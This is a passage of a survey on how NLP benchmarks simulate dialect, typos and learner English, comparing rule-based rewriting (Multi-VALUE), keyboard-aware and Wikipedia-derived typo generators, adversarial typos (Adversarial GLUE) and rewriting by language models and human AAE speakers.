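People who have used eWAVE for rewriting disagree about whether the result contains too much dialect or too little. *DialectLLM* gave eWAVE-based guidelines to a language model and showed the resulting dialogues to native linguists, many of whom found the grammar too extreme or wrongly applied. The paper attributes this to eWAVE's broad categories. One feature, for example, covers any plural "you" other than "you" itself, including "y'all", "youse" and "you guys", without specifying which dialect uses which. Multi-VALUE's rule for that feature produces "y'all", which an Australian would be less likely to say than "youse".

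*Metric-Construction Coupling Inflates Measured Synthetic Dialect Recovery* (2026) found the opposite problem in another synthetic pipeline that borrows Multi-VALUE's three probability levels. Even when every rule applied at every opportunity, the synthetic text contained less dialect than real text because the list had too few features. The pipeline also drew each sentence's dialect density from the distribution in real text, since a fixed setting makes sentences more alike than real ones are, but this made no appreciable difference.

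Both findings can be true. A program that covers only some of a dialect's features can overuse them and still miss most of what makes the dialect recognizable. Multi-VALUE is open to this criticism because it includes no dialect vocabulary. Lowering the probabilities would make individual features less conspicuous but would also move the text closer to SAE.

Fixed probabilities also can't reproduce how speakers adjust to the setting. Someone who drops "is" while joking with a friend may keep it in a complaint to a bank, and their use of other dialect features will tend to shift at the same time.

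Kortmann, Lunkenheimer and Ehret's *eWAVE 3.0* describes the grammar of spontaneous speech, but benchmarks consist of written text. *Analyzing Dialectical Biases in LLMs for Knowledge and Reasoning Benchmarks* (2025), which used Multi-VALUE to rewrite exam-style questions, lists this mismatch as a limitation. People may write their dialect differently from how they speak it, and may also make typos that the rules don't add. The AAE speakers who worked on VALUE objected to the spelling "dey" for "there are", which the team had taken from a linguistics book, and some preferred "dey're".

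### How GLUE-dialect uses the rules

For GLUE-dialect, Wegmann and colleagues ran Multi-VALUE on their four GLUE tasks. They picked one of five dialects at random for each item: Appalachian, Chicano, Colloquial Singapore, Indian or urban African American English. If an item has two texts, such as a pair of questions, both get the same dialect.

The two questions in a pair may still get different dialect features. For example, the extra "me" in "hire me an ethical hacker" is rated A in Appalachian English, so both hacker questions gain it. In urban AAE it is rated B, which gives each question a 60% chance of gaining it. If the program decides separately for each question, both gain "me" 36% of the time, only one does 48%, and neither does 16%. A model that relies on matching words would have a harder time with pairs where only one question gains the word.

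The GLUE-dialect score averages results over the five dialects. If a model lost ten points on Singapore English and nothing on the other four, the reported drop would be about two points. A researcher would have to split the results by dialect to find out which speakers a model serves badly.

Some items in GLUE-dialect contain no dialect. Multi-VALUE failed on 3% to 18% of each task, leaving those items in SAE, and the rules probably ran without error on other items but changed nothing. If the Chicano rules left the same share of GLUE items unchanged as of CoQA questions, that would be up to another 16% of the benchmark. The true figure is probably lower, because many GLUE sentences are longer than a conversational question and have more places for a rule to apply.

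### Where the rules break

Fixed expressions are a common source of errors. The null-genitive rule removes the possessive from any name that has one, so it turns the sweets called Reese's Pieces into "Reese Pieces", but speakers don't adapt brand names to their dialect. The AAE speakers who checked VALUE also rejected changes to the verb in the idiom "just goes to show".

Questions cause trouble for the rules because their word order differs from that of statements. Some of the speakers objected when the existential rule turned "is there a place?" into "is it a place?", which has a different meaning. They also ruled out dropping "is" in questions.

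Ellipsis, leaving out words that the reader can supply, is harder to detect. In "I like Bill's new wine, but Max's old is even better", "wine" is missing after "old", and AAE does not allow "is" to be dropped too. The team designed the rule to exclude such cases, but the speakers still found errors of this kind.

A rule that is correct in general can also make a particular sentence ambiguous. Dropping the possessive ending turns "someone's deleted Instagram account" into "someone deleted Instagram account", which can be read as saying that someone deleted an account.

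Some published examples apply a rule where its own conditions don't allow it. Negative concord should apply only to indefinite objects, yet VALUE changed "not to perform the analyses covered in section 603" to "not to perform no analyses covered in section 603". The original refers to particular analyses and the new version does not, so the meaning changes even for a reader who knows AAE.

Other errors start with the parser. GLUE includes speech transcripts with false starts and missing punctuation, which parsers handle badly. In one transcript, a speaker says "i don't really care for snow peas". VALUE's version is "i don't really care fa snow no peas", which wrongly puts the negative inside the noun "snow peas". The part-of-speech tagger also sometimes mistook a noun for a verb, and the program then changed the noun's ending.

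Multi-VALUE applies its rules one after another, so edits that are reasonable on their own can also combine badly. In an example on the annotators' screen, "What was it called?" became "What-all have been it called?" "What-all" is a documented plural of "what", and some dialects use a present perfect where SAE has a simple past. But the program seems to have replaced "was" with "have been" without moving "been" after "it".

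Speakers accepted most individual edits, but errors add up in dialects that need many edits per sentence. If each edit is right 96% of the time and the errors are independent, a sentence with five edits is entirely right only about 82% of the time. The most heavily rewritten dialects are therefore likely to have the most faulty items, which overstates the drop in model scores on those dialects.

### Why VALUE did not use style transfer

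In 2022 the main alternative to rules was neural style transfer, in which a model learns from examples to restate a text in another style. Ziems and colleagues tried one such system, STRAP. They used a paraphrasing model to reword AAE tweets, then trained GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, to turn the paraphrases back into the originals. GPT-2 could then rewrite a paraphrased SAE sentence in the style of the tweets.

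STRAP's output was more varied than VALUE's, and at times livelier. It turned "you are absurdly suspicious" into "you look weird as hell". But it also changed the meaning of some sentences. A claim that the real market for filters "isn't Mom and Dad" but Dilbert's boss became "Dilbert not a momma or a dad lmao". STRAP dropped the name of the person another sentence was about, and turned one rambling sentence into a long string of "yea". It left "They will lose over $250,000" unchanged, whereas VALUE produced "They gon lose over $250,000".

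The team chose rules mainly because if a rewrite drops a detail from the premise of an entailment item, such as the mention of Dilbert's boss, the original label may be wrong. They also wanted to add one feature at a time and see which ones caused errors, which is difficult with a system that rewrites a whole sentence at once.

The comparison was informal. The team published 15 sentences side by side but did not count how often each system changed the meaning. VALUE's column includes the snow peas example and "asking his ass to explain" for "asking him to explain", which keeps the facts but makes a polite sentence rude to many readers. The case against STRAP is still convincing, because its worst errors replace the content of a sentence, while most of VALUE's errors affect only part of one. But STRAP is built on GPT-2, so its results are weak evidence of what later language models can do.

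Rules have stayed in use partly because other people can inspect them. *A Framework for Auditing Chatbots for Dialect-Based Quality-of-Service Harms* (2025) advises auditors to choose tools that are built and validated for dialect and based on linguistic data. It uses Multi-VALUE as its example but stresses that the tool is not perfect. An auditor who doubts a Multi-VALUE sentence can look up which rules changed it and which eWAVE ratings triggered them.

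## Adding typos and spelling changes

Adding typos is simpler than rewriting grammar, because the program only edits letters and does not need to parse the sentence. Most programs use four operations, each modelled on a common typing slip. This is what they do to one of the Quora questions:

| Operation | Result | Slip it imitates |
|---|---|---|
| None | How do I hire an ethical hacker? | |
| Insert | How do I hire an ethicasl hacker? | Hitting a second key along with the right one |
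| Delete | How do I hie an ethical hacker? | Missing a key |
| Substitute | How do I hire an ethical hackwr? | Hitting the key next to the right one |
| Swap | How do I hire an ehtical hacker? | One hand getting ahead of the other |

The damage to the text depends on three settings: the share of words the program changes, the number of edits per word, and which words are eligible. One edit can turn "ethical" into "ehtical", which is easy to read, but two more could make it "ehtcisl". A typo in "the" rarely matters, while a single substitution can turn "not" into "now" and may change the answer.

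Programs that add typos often change a smaller share of words than researchers specify. In *Training on Synthetic Noise Improves Robustness to Natural Noise in Machine Translation* (2019), a setting of 6.25% changed only 2.44% of the words because the program took its errors from a list that lacked many words.

### The construction of GLUE-typo

Wegmann and colleagues made GLUE-typo with *TextFlint* (Gui, Wang and colleagues, 2021), a toolkit for testing language software that offers 20 general-purpose ways of altering a text. They say they used random character swapping and a list of common spelling errors, which are separate functions in the toolkit.

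By default, TextFlint's typo function picks one of the four operations at random and leaves the first and last letters of a word unchanged. When an operation requires a new letter, the function draws one at random, regardless of keyboard position. This probably explains "hackprs" in the GLUE-typo example, where a "p" has replaced an "e" even though the two keys are far apart. "Hackprs" is also unlikely to be on any list of common misspellings, so "swapping" in the paper's description seems to include substitution.

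The toolkit's documentation links the typo function to an early study of such noise, *Synthetic and Natural Noise Both Break Neural Machine Translation* (Belinkov and Bisk, 2017). Belinkov and Bisk tested translation systems that read text character by character. The systems failed on moderately noisy text that people had no trouble understanding.

TextFlint's misspelling function changes only words on its list. By default, it also uses the list in reverse. If the list gives "lead" as a misspelling of "led", the function can turn "led" into "lead" and a correct "lead" into "led".

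Wegmann and colleagues do not report what share of words they changed. TextFlint's default for both functions is 30%, with at least one change and at most ten per text. The documentation describes this as a percentage of characters, but the code in TextFlint multiplies it by the number of words and punctuation marks, then rounds down. One pass therefore has these targets:

| Words and punctuation marks in the text | Words to change | Share |
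|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 33% |
| 8 | 2 | 25% |
| 20 | 6 | 30% |
| 60 | 10 | 17% |

With these defaults, a long Wikipedia sentence in QNLI would get proportionally fewer errors than a short question in QQP. Part of any difference between the two tasks would then come from the cap of ten.

The published example seems to have more errors than a single pass would produce. It changes 8 of the 13 words in the two hacker questions, or 62%. At the default rate, one pass would change two words in each question, so running both functions could produce the four changes found in each. But TextFlint also skips a list of very common words, and such lists usually include "can" and "do", which both have errors in the example. The team may therefore have used other settings. Anyone comparing GLUE-typo with another typo benchmark should first count the changed words in the data.

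### Typos that follow the keyboard

Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors*, tried to make the errors more like those of real typists. Their program, MulTypo, covers 12 languages and uses the keyboard layout of each. It works as follows:

1. Multiply the number of words by the chosen rate and round to get the number of typos. For the seven words of "How do I hire an ethical hacker?", a rate of 10% gives one typo, 40% gives three and 70% gives five.
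2. Pick a word, favouring longer ones.
3. Pick a position in the word, favouring the middle and end, where studies of typing find more errors.
4. Pick one of the four operations and apply it.
5. Halve that word's chance of being picked again, and repeat until there are enough typos.

The chance of picking a word w in step 2 depends on the square root of its length |w|:

P(w) = √|w| / Σ√|w|

The sum in the denominator runs over all the words in the text. In the hacker question, "ethical" has a 21% chance of getting the first typo, "do" has an 11% chance and "I" has an 8% chance. If length made no difference, each word would have a 14% chance. Longer words give a typist more chances to make a mistake, but the square root limits how much length raises a word's chance of getting a typo.

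The keyboard layout limits the typos that MulTypo can make. MulTypo can replace a letter only with one from a neighbouring key, so it cannot turn "hackers" into "hackprs". It can swap two letters only if a touch typist would type them with different hands. For example, it can turn "ethical" into "ehtical", because the left hand types "t" and the right hand types "h", but it cannot turn "hire" into "hier", because the left hand types both "r" and "e".

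MulTypo also leaves numbers unchanged, whether they are written as digits or as words such as "three" and "million", because a typo that turned 50 into 40 in a mathematics problem would change the correct answer. Zhao and colleagues accept that this makes the errors slightly less realistic. They also keep typos out of the instructions to the model, so only the test item changes.

To find out whether the errors looked human, the team asked at least 15 people per language to judge 30 sentences. Half had MulTypo errors, and half had errors made with the same four operations but without the keyboard limits. English participants called an average of 10 of the 15 MulTypo sentences natural, against 4.8 of the others. In Arabic, the difference was not significant (6.0 against 6.6). The English result is good evidence that keyboard layout matters, but it shows only that the errors look plausible.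 People may make them in quite different proportions.

MulTypo models only physical keyboards. On a phone, people hit different wrong keys, and autocorrect can replace a typo with a correctly spelled word the writer did not intend. None of MulTypo's four operations is designed to produce autocorrect errors of this kind.

Zhao and colleagues tested typo rates of 10%, 40% and 70%. A 70% rate means about five typos in a seven-word question, which very few people make, so the 10% results are probably the most relevant to ordinary users. The higher rates show how performance declines as text gets harder to read.

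In *Individual and Combined Effects of English as a Second Language and Typos*, Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested four models, including ChatGPT-5.2 and DeepSeek-V3.2, at the same three typo rates. They added typos both to standard English and to text that Trans-EnV had rewritten as ESL English. This design is sensible because people writing in a second language can also make typos, and a benchmark with only one kind of change cannot measure the combined effect.

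### Errors that Wikipedia editors corrected

Another approach is to collect errors that people have actually made. For WikiTypo, Aliakbarzadeh, Flek and Karimi (2025), in *Exploring Robustness of Multilingual LLMs on Real-World Noisy Data*, searched the edit histories of Wikipedia pages for words that an editor had replaced. They kept a pair of words if:

- the two differed by one inserted, deleted or substituted character;
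- neither contained special characters;
- both had at least two characters.

The English list has 9,370 pairs, each matching a correct word with a wrong version of it. To add errors to a test, the program looks for words on the list and replaces some of them with the wrong version. It changes at most 20% of the words in a text, and no more than four. In the English part of XNLI, a multilingual version of the MNLI entailment task, 14% of the words changed.

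The errors are real, but the filter leaves some out. Swapping two letters counts as two edits by this measure, so the filter excludes slips like "ehtical", although such swaps are one of the four basic typing errors.

The filter also lets in changes that are not typos. In one of the team's German examples, "hören" (hear) becomes "hörten" (heard), a correctly spelled word in a different tense. In a French one, "je veux" (I want) becomes "je veut", which sounds the same but has the wrong verb ending. The writer is more likely to have got the spelling wrong than to have mistyped it. Zhao and colleagues likewise note that WikiTypo includes some words with different meanings.

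The method used to add typos affects scores even when the error rate is the same. Zhao and colleagues gave Gemma-3-4B school mathematics problems in four languages at a 40% error rate. It scored 42.7 with MulTypo errors, 36.2 with WikiTypo errors and 26.0 with random ones. The researchers suggest that models cope better with human-like typos because they saw similar ones in training. That may explain part of the gap, but MulTypo also leaves numbers unchanged. If the other two methods did not, some of the gap would come from altered quantities in the problems.

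### Typos chosen to mislead a model

Adversarial methods, unlike those above, use a model's answers to choose where to put errors, searching for changes that make the model fail. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2021) applied several such methods to five GLUE tasks in *Adversarial GLUE*, using a program called TextBugger to add typos.

TextBugger first finds the words that matter most to the model's answer, and then tries five kinds of edit on them:

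- putting a space inside a short word;
- deleting a letter;
- replacing a letter with one from a neighbouring key;
- replacing a character with one that looks similar, such as "o" with "0";
- swapping two letters in a longer word.

People rarely make the look-alike change by accident, but someone trying to get an insult past a filter might well use it.

The team attacked three models trained on GLUE: BERT, RoBERTa and an ensemble of RoBERTa models. They designed each altered item to mislead one of the models and kept it only if it misled all three. They then discarded items in which more than 15% of the words had changed, and human annotators checked that the original label still held.

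One surviving item comes from QNLI, a task of classifying whether a sentence answers a question. The question is what the population of the Dutch Republic was before an emigration. The sentence describes the arrivals as "a huge influx" compared with the republic's whole population but ends just before the number, so the correct answer is no. Changing "huge" to "hu ge" made all three models answer yes, although the word has no bearing on whether the number is there.

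The selection removed most attacks. On SST-2, the film-review task, TextBugger misled its target model on 88% of the sentences the model had classified correctly. After all the checks, the figure was about 9%. The final test set has 933 typo items across the five tasks.

### Average use and the worst case

Random typos measure how often a model fails when errors fall by chance. Adversarial typos measure whether anyone can find an error that makes it fail. For a single test item, let t be one of the typos that the method allows, p(t) the chance of that typo, and c(t) equal to 1 if the model still answers correctly and 0 if it does not. The two scores for the item are:

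Average case = Σ p(t) · c(t)

Worst case = the lowest c(t) for any allowed t

Suppose a sentence has 200 possible typos, all equally likely, and a model answers correctly with 196 of them. The model's average-case score on that sentence is 98%, but its worst-case score is 0% because an attacker can choose one of the four typos that cause a wrong answer. If every sentence in a test were like this, the model would score about 98% on random typos and 0% against an attacker who tries every typo.

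The average score is more useful for questions on Quora, because the people asking them have no reason to look for the four typos that confuse the model. For moderation, the worst-case score matters more, since people trying to get abuse past the system can keep trying until something works.

Gui and colleagues' TextFlint includes functions that alter text, such as by adding typos and misspellings, without using the model under test. It also has a separate set of 16 attack methods that require the model's prediction scores.

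Adversarial GLUE is a fixed set of items, so it only approximates the worst case for models that were not attacked when it was built. A newer model may handle "hu ge" correctly but fail on a typo that nobody tried. The set is also biased against models that resemble BERT and RoBERTa, because every typo item in it caused errors in models of those two kinds.

Adversarial GLUE also leaves out the sentences that TextBugger failed to turn into misleading items. If an attack works on 10 sentences out of 100, only those 10 can enter the benchmark. A score of 40% therefore does not mean that typos can make a model fail on 60% of ordinary inputs.

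A drop in score on GLUE-typo is not comparable to a drop on Adversarial GLUE. Adversarial GLUE changes at most 15% of the words in a typo item, compared with 62% in the published GLUE-typo example, but it picks the words whose changes reduce accuracy the most. A lower score on Adversarial GLUE therefore does not mean that its text is noisier.

GLUE-typo averages over program-generated errors, some of which real typists would rarely make, so it doesn't directly measure average use either. MulTypo at 10% is probably closer, at least for people using a physical keyboard.

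### Spelling variants that follow a pattern

Random typos are a poor test of how a model handles spellings that people use on purpose, such as British "colour", phonetic "doin" and the texting form "2night". A program that makes random edits would turn "color" into "colour" only if it happened to insert a letter, pick "u" and place it before the "r". TextFlint's default typo settings cannot turn "doing" into "doin" because they protect the last letter.

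Even if a program occasionally produced these forms, it would mix them with errors like "hackprs". A British writer who uses "colour" usually writes "centre" and "travelled" too, but a program that makes random changes would not reliably produce all three together.

The two kinds of spelling also appear in training data at very different rates. "Colour" and "doin" are common online, so a model trained on web text has probably seen them many times, but it may never have seen "hackprs". It could handle every regular variant well and still lose many points on GLUE-typo. The reverse is also possible if a model treats "2night" as a name or a code.

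Wegmann and colleagues use British and American spelling as an example of variation that a robust model should ignore, but neither GLUE-typo nor GLUE-dialect tests this spelling difference separately from other changes.

Two of the other resources mix some regular variants with other material. "Colour" and "color" are one letter apart, so if a Wikipedia editor changed one to the other, the pair would pass WikiTypo's filter and count as a typo. VALUE's dictionary is a better test of regular variants than GLUE-typo, but it combines casual spellings with AAE vocabulary, and either could cause a drop in score.

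A cleaner test would be easy to build for British and American English. A program could replace every word on a list of paired spellings and leave the rest of the text unchanged, and researchers could then compare a model's scores on the two versions. Phonetic and texting forms would take more care because writers use them selectively, and "r" for "are" does not suit every sentence. Testing each type in a separate copy of the benchmark would show which ones lower scores.

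Some recent work studies regular variation in other languages. Ravikiran and colleagues (2026), in *Do Tokenizers Fail on Informal Hindi Expressions?*, found that splitting text into tokens was a serious bottleneck for models handling informal Hindi, especially when the writing crosses from one script to another. Many Hindi speakers type the language in Latin letters, where a word can have several common spellings, none of which is a typo.

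## Rewriting by language models and by people

Hand-written rules often fail on tests that are longer and more technical than GLUE. *EnDive* (Gupta, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) used Multi-VALUE's rules to convert samples from 12 datasets into five dialects. The rules converted every item into AAE. For Chicano, Indian, Jamaican and Colloquial Singapore English, they converted 36% to 42% of the items from BoolQ, which asks yes-or-no questions about Wikipedia passages, and 12% of those from HumanEval, a set of programming problems.

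Even when the rules finished rewriting an item, the result could read badly. One mathematics problem in the Chicano English version includes the question, "How many hours might will it take her to read 120 page?" Multi-VALUE also has no dialect vocabulary, and Lee and colleagues object that someone has to write each rule by hand. Researchers therefore turned to language models, which can rewrite almost any text, and to dialect speakers.

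### Asking a model for the dialect

The simplest method is to show a model a few sentences in the dialect and ask it to rewrite the test in that dialect. Gupta, Yurtseven and colleagues (2024) did this for AAE in *AAVENUE*, using GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model. They sampled 1,000 items per task from SST-2 and from four tasks in SuperGLUE, GLUE's harder successor: BoolQ, MultiRC (questions that draw on several sentences), COPA (choosing a cause or an effect) and WSC (working out what a pronoun refers to).

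Their prompt contained three example sentences from VALUE. One is "Cochran pontificated windily for da camera", which is standard English apart from "da". Another has "dat", "gud" and "asking his ass to explain". The respellings seem to come from VALUE's dictionary, whose changes the project's AAE speakers had not checked, so the prompt probably included some of the rules' worst faults.

EnDive extends the method to five dialects and 12 datasets, including ones for programming, mathematics and logic. GPT-4o rewrote the text using three examples per dialect. EnDive describes these examples as coming from eWAVE, but its three AAE examples are the same as those in AAVENUE.

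The examples seem to have had little effect on the output. The Jamaican ones are close to standard English, such as a sentence about the region "combining British and Western influences". But GPT-4o wrote "All di people dem weh live inna Lawton Park use di zip code 98199", which is much closer to Jamaican Creole, usually treated by linguists as a separate language. The model's version of Jamaican speech must have come mainly from its training data.

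GPT-4o also changed details unrelated to dialect. In an Indian English version of a mathematics problem, it changed the price of a drink from $0.25 to 25 paise an ounce and the amount the buyer brings from $2 to 2 rupees. The answer, in ounces, is still correct because the model converted every amount in the same way. If the problem had asked for a sum of money, the label would have been in the wrong currency.

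Gupta and colleagues then removed any EnDive item too similar to its original. They measured similarity with BLEU, a score from 0 to 1 for how many word sequences two texts share, and set the limit at 0.7. On one logic test, this removed 74% of the Indian English items and 0.2% of the Jamaican ones. The remaining Indian English items are the ones GPT-4o altered most, so a model's score on them may be a poor guide to how the model handles ordinary Indian English.

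*Disparities in LLM Reasoning Accuracy and Explanations* (2025) prompted a language model to convert 2,850 multiple-choice questions into AAE by following 13 translation rules listed in the prompt.

### Who preferred the model's text

Both Gupta teams asked language models to choose between the new text and a rule-based version of the same item. The table shows how often each judge chose the new text, from its least favourable comparison to its most favourable:

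| Benchmark and rival | Judge | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAVENUE against VALUE | GPT-4o-mini | 66% | 90% |
| | GPT-4-turbo | 62% | 95% |
| | GPT-4o | 74% | 100% |
| | Gemini-1.5-Flash | 43% | 94% |
| | Gemini-1.5-Pro | 14% | 88% |
| EnDive against Multi-VALUE | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 95% | 100% |
| | GPT-4o | 74% | 100% |
| | Gemini 1.5 | 70% | 100% |

The lowest figure, 14%, is for MultiRC passages. Every percentage in that comparison is a multiple of one seventh, so the comparison may rest on as few as seven passages. But Gemini-1.5-Pro also preferred VALUE for BoolQ questions, by 53% to 44%. EnDive has no such comparison for Chicano English because Multi-VALUE's failures and the BLEU filter left too few items.

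Three of AAVENUE's five judges belong to the same family as the model that wrote the text, and *Play Favorites* (2025) found that GPT and Claude judges tend to give higher scores to models from their own families. This bias can't explain all of the judges' preferences, though. In EnDive, Claude preferred GPT-4o's text even more consistently than GPT-4o did, although no Claude model had written any of the text.

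The teams also used automatic measures, with mixed results. AAVENUE's BoolQ passages scored 76.6 out of 100 for quality, against 58.2 for VALUE's, but VALUE scored higher for fluency on MultiRC passages (57.6 against 51.7). The EnDive team used BARTScore, in which a language model estimates how closely a rewrite matches its source. EnDive scored higher on all 12 datasets in Indian English and lower on all 12 in Jamaican English. These scores probably reflect how far the rewrites are from SAE more than how good they are. One of EnDive's sample Indian English sentences begins "If a legislator is found guilty of stealing government funds", which is plain SAE.

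Speakers rated both benchmarks well. Ten AAE speakers from the Bronx and Queens rated AAVENUE's text, and the averages for each task were between 7.0 and 7.3 out of 10. For EnDive, native speakers rated 120 items, and the averages for each dialect were between 6.0 and 6.6 out of 7 for faithfulness, fluency and formality. But neither paper reports speakers' ratings of the rule-based text. The direct comparisons all come from other language models, although the published examples make it plausible that speakers would prefer the models' versions.

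### Trans-EnV applies one feature at a time

Lee and colleagues wanted a language model's flexibility without leaving it to decide what a dialect is. Trans-EnV rewrites a sentence as follows:

1. Take the features that eWAVE rates as pervasive or obligatory in the dialect.
2. Have GPT-4 write a guideline for each feature. The qualification step asks yes-or-no questions about whether the feature can apply, and the application step describes the edit.
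3. Put the features in random order.
4. Give the sentence and the first guideline to Gemma-2-27B, an open Google model. It makes the edit only if every answer is yes.
5. Ask Llama-3.3-70B, an open Meta model, whether the edit changed the meaning. If it did, go back to the previous version.
6. Repeat steps 4 and 5 with the next feature until none are left.

A sentence passes the qualification step for the feature "myself" in place of "I" if "I" is part of a subject joined by "and" or "or". For example, "My brother and I left" qualifies and becomes "My brother and myself left", but "I left" does not qualify.

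One of the team's examples is a mathematics problem that begins "There are 66 fish in the fish tank." The first feature adds a regular plural ending to nouns with irregular plurals, so "fish" becomes "fishs" throughout. The second uses "there's" with plural subjects, which gives "There's 66 fishs in the fish tank." Neither change affects the numbers or the answer.

"Fishs" is strange, since someone who regularized the plural would almost certainly write "fishes". Multi-VALUE makes the same mistake in one of EnDive's comparisons ("All eels are fishs"), so a language model that follows a guideline literally can produce output as clumsy as a program's. The meaning checker would not catch this error, because it is instructed to ignore grammar.

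Applying the features in random order keeps the same one from always being applied first when two could change the same words. Suppose one feature turns "there are" into "it's" and another turns it into "there's". Whichever is applied first leaves no "there are" for the other to change.

Trans-EnV applies about two linguistic features per item on average, but the number varies widely. It applies 7.6 per item for Newfoundland English in WinoGrande, a test of what a word refers to. In TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, it left 93% of items unchanged for the English of south-east England, so a model's score on that version almost entirely measures performance on Standard American English.

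Lee and colleagues chose their 18 dialects by grouping the varieties in eWAVE by grammar and keeping the groups that contained well-known dialects. The 18 include Scottish, Irish, Australian and African American English, as well as the English of Tristan da Cunha, an island with a few hundred inhabitants. They do not include Indian, Nigerian or Singapore English. The average over these dialects therefore poorly represents the world's English speakers.

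### How Trans-EnV imitates learners

The 20 ESL varieties combine ten first languages with two proficiency levels. The languages are Arabic, Mandarin Chinese, French, German, Italian, Japanese, Portuguese, Russian, Spanish and Turkish. The levels are basic (A) and intermediate (B) on the Common European Framework, a standard scale for language learners. The team left out the advanced level because it is close to native English.

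The program first replaces difficult words until no more than 15% of the words are above the learner's level, because real texts at these levels also contain a few advanced words. Some items, especially legal questions, could not be simplified this far, so the team dropped them. Only 52% of MMLU's exam questions remained at level A, so a fair comparison has to use the SAE versions of those same questions.

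To imitate the grammar of a level A writer, Trans-EnV removes the structures that learners master only at level B or C. It takes these levels from the English Grammar Profile, a catalogue based on learners' writing that lists 1,222 grammatical skills by level.

The features linked to a first language come from three collections of learners' essays. Lee and colleagues ran a grammar checker on the essays, sorted its output into 42 kinds of error, and tested which kinds were associated with each first language. They compared only writers at the same proficiency level, so that differences in proficiency would not be mistaken for effects of the first language. They found about ten features per language at each level. Japanese speakers, for example, left out required articles, and Russian speakers left out verbs.

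Some of these associations are probably accidental. The team tested 42 kinds of error in ten languages at two levels, which makes 840 comparisons. With a 5% threshold and no further correction, about 42 of these would pass by chance, and the team found roughly 200 features. The team checked the features against earlier research and with a specialist in second-language acquisition. But some of them are also common among native speakers, such as confusing "affects" with "effects", which is on the list for Turkish, and writing "couple times" for "a couple of times", which is on four lists.

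ESL features can also obscure a problem's meaning more than "fishs" does. In another of the team's examples, "Joe has twice as many cars as Robert" becomes "Joe has twice many car Robert", and the reader has to guess that the sentence compares the two men.

### ReDial: problems rewritten by AAE speakers

In *Assessing Dialect Fairness and Robustness of Large Language Models in Reasoning Tasks*, Lin, Mao and colleagues (2024) paid people to rewrite the problems. They thought rewriting by rules would miss context, and that a model used as a translator might have the biases they wanted to measure. Their benchmark, ReDial, has 1,216 problems taken from seven tests of programming, mathematics, logic and planning.

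A data company recruited the 13 writers, who identified themselves as proficient AAE speakers. Those who worked on programming problems had a background in computer science. The eleven who gave personal details were nine men and two women aged 23 to 35, all with university degrees. Older speakers, or those who had not been to university, might well have written differently.

The guidelines required writers to make each problem sound natural without changing its intent. Writers could add or remove filler but could not change numbers, units, names, equations or function names. The website blocked copying and pasting to discourage the use of AI.

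One AAE speaker rewrote each problem, and a second checked that the rewrite sounded natural and edited it if necessary. People who did not speak AAE then checked the essential information. Finally, the team asked GPT-4o three times whether each rewrite was a valid paraphrase, and inspected by hand any that it rejected all three times. The team sent faulty rewrites back to AAE speakers to correct.

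In a typical rewrite, "John is raising money for a school trip" became "John been raisin' money fo' a school trip". The writers also reworded instructions, changing "Encode the final answer" to "wrap that answer up", and added a remark to one programming problem explaining why its first test case should return "False". The published samples also contain typos such as "tehn" for "then". ReDial therefore tests dialect grammar together with informal instructions, added remarks and some typos.

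When Lin and colleagues applied Multi-VALUE's AAE rules to the SAE problems, scores generally fell less than they did on the human versions, even with the rules at full strength. They conclude that rules miss much of what makes real dialect difficult. That is plausible, but the reworded instructions could account for part of the difference. The tokens "up" and "in" were among the five that best distinguished the AAE text from the SAE text, and the team traced them to phrases such as "wrap it up".

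*The Dialect Tax* (2026) rebuilt ReDial from the original datasets and found many small inconsistencies in punctuation, capitalization and grammar, some from the original tests and others from ReDial. Where the two conflicted, the researchers used the original.

### Rules, models and people compared

| | Rules | Free prompting | Trans-EnV | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control of single features | Strong | Weak | Fairly strong | Weak |
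| Naturalness | Often stilted | Usually fluent, sometimes nearly SAE | Uneven | Probably the best |
| Cost | Much work to write, little to run | Low | About ten hours of computing per dataset | Wages for every item |
| Repeating the rewrite | Easy | Hard once a company changes its model | Possible, since the rewriting models are open | Impossible |
| Main risk of stereotype | Overused features | Invented slang and content | Overused features | Writers who exaggerate |

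Cost largely explains why the benchmarks differ so much in size. Trans-EnV contains about 952,000 items, nearly 800 times as many as ReDial, for which Lin and colleagues could afford only one writer per problem. Being able to repeat a rewrite matters less once a team has published the rewritten text, because everyone can then test models on the same copy, but it still matters to anyone who wants to add a new dataset in the same dialect.

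Naturalness is harder to judge than the table suggests. In *My LLM might Mimic AAE* (2025), Black Americans rated passages that models had continued in AAE. They generally scored the models' text at least as highly as the human originals. They also saw more AAE in it. On a scale where negative numbers mean disagreement, GPT's continuations of interview transcripts scored 1.18 for containing AAE features, while the speakers' own words scored 0.18.

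*Evaluating the Usage of African-American Vernacular English in Large Language Models* (2026) counted grammatical features and found that models tended to use too few. These results are compatible if readers respond mostly to vocabulary and spelling. A text full of "da" and "finna" can look like heavy dialect even if its grammar is close to SAE. The models also produced stereotyped content about African Americans, usually in a very positive tone.

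Rewriting can add stereotypes to a benchmark even when the source text has nothing to do with identity. In an EnDive mathematics problem, James writes to two friends, who become "homies" in GPT-4o's Chicano English version, though the dialect's grammar doesn't require the change. People can exaggerate too. Someone paid to write a logic puzzle in AAE may use more dialect than they would when asking a chatbot for help. Trans-EnV's guidelines at least limit a model to features that linguists have recorded.

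### When the writer's family takes the test

Three benchmarks test a model that also helped build them. GPT-4o generated the text of EnDive, scored its fluency and judged it against text from Multi-VALUE. GPT-4o-mini generated the text of AAVENUE and was one of its judges. Llama-3.3-70B checks the text in Trans-EnV. Of the six other models tested in Trans-EnV, only Qwen-2.5-72B has no connection to a company whose model helped build the benchmark.

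A model might find its own writing easier to understand. *Silencer* (2025) found that models generally do better on benchmarks they generated themselves. Xu, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *When LLMs Benchmark Themselves*, measured the effect in translation, mostly from languages with little online text. They had Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4 write test passages, and ranked the three models' translations. When a model had only written the passages, it ranked 0.09 to 0.24 places higher than it did on its rivals' tests. When it also judged the translations, the advantage grew to 0.26 to 0.55 places.

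Dialect benchmarks avoid the larger of these effects in their accuracy scores, because the labels come from the original datasets and no model judges the answers. The text itself could still give some models an advantage. Xu and colleagues found that each model relied on its own narrow set of patterns in languages it knew less well, and a model may do the same in a dialect. Llama could also gain from being Trans-EnV's checker, because it discards edits it classifies as changing the meaning, and those may be the edits it would have misread in the test.

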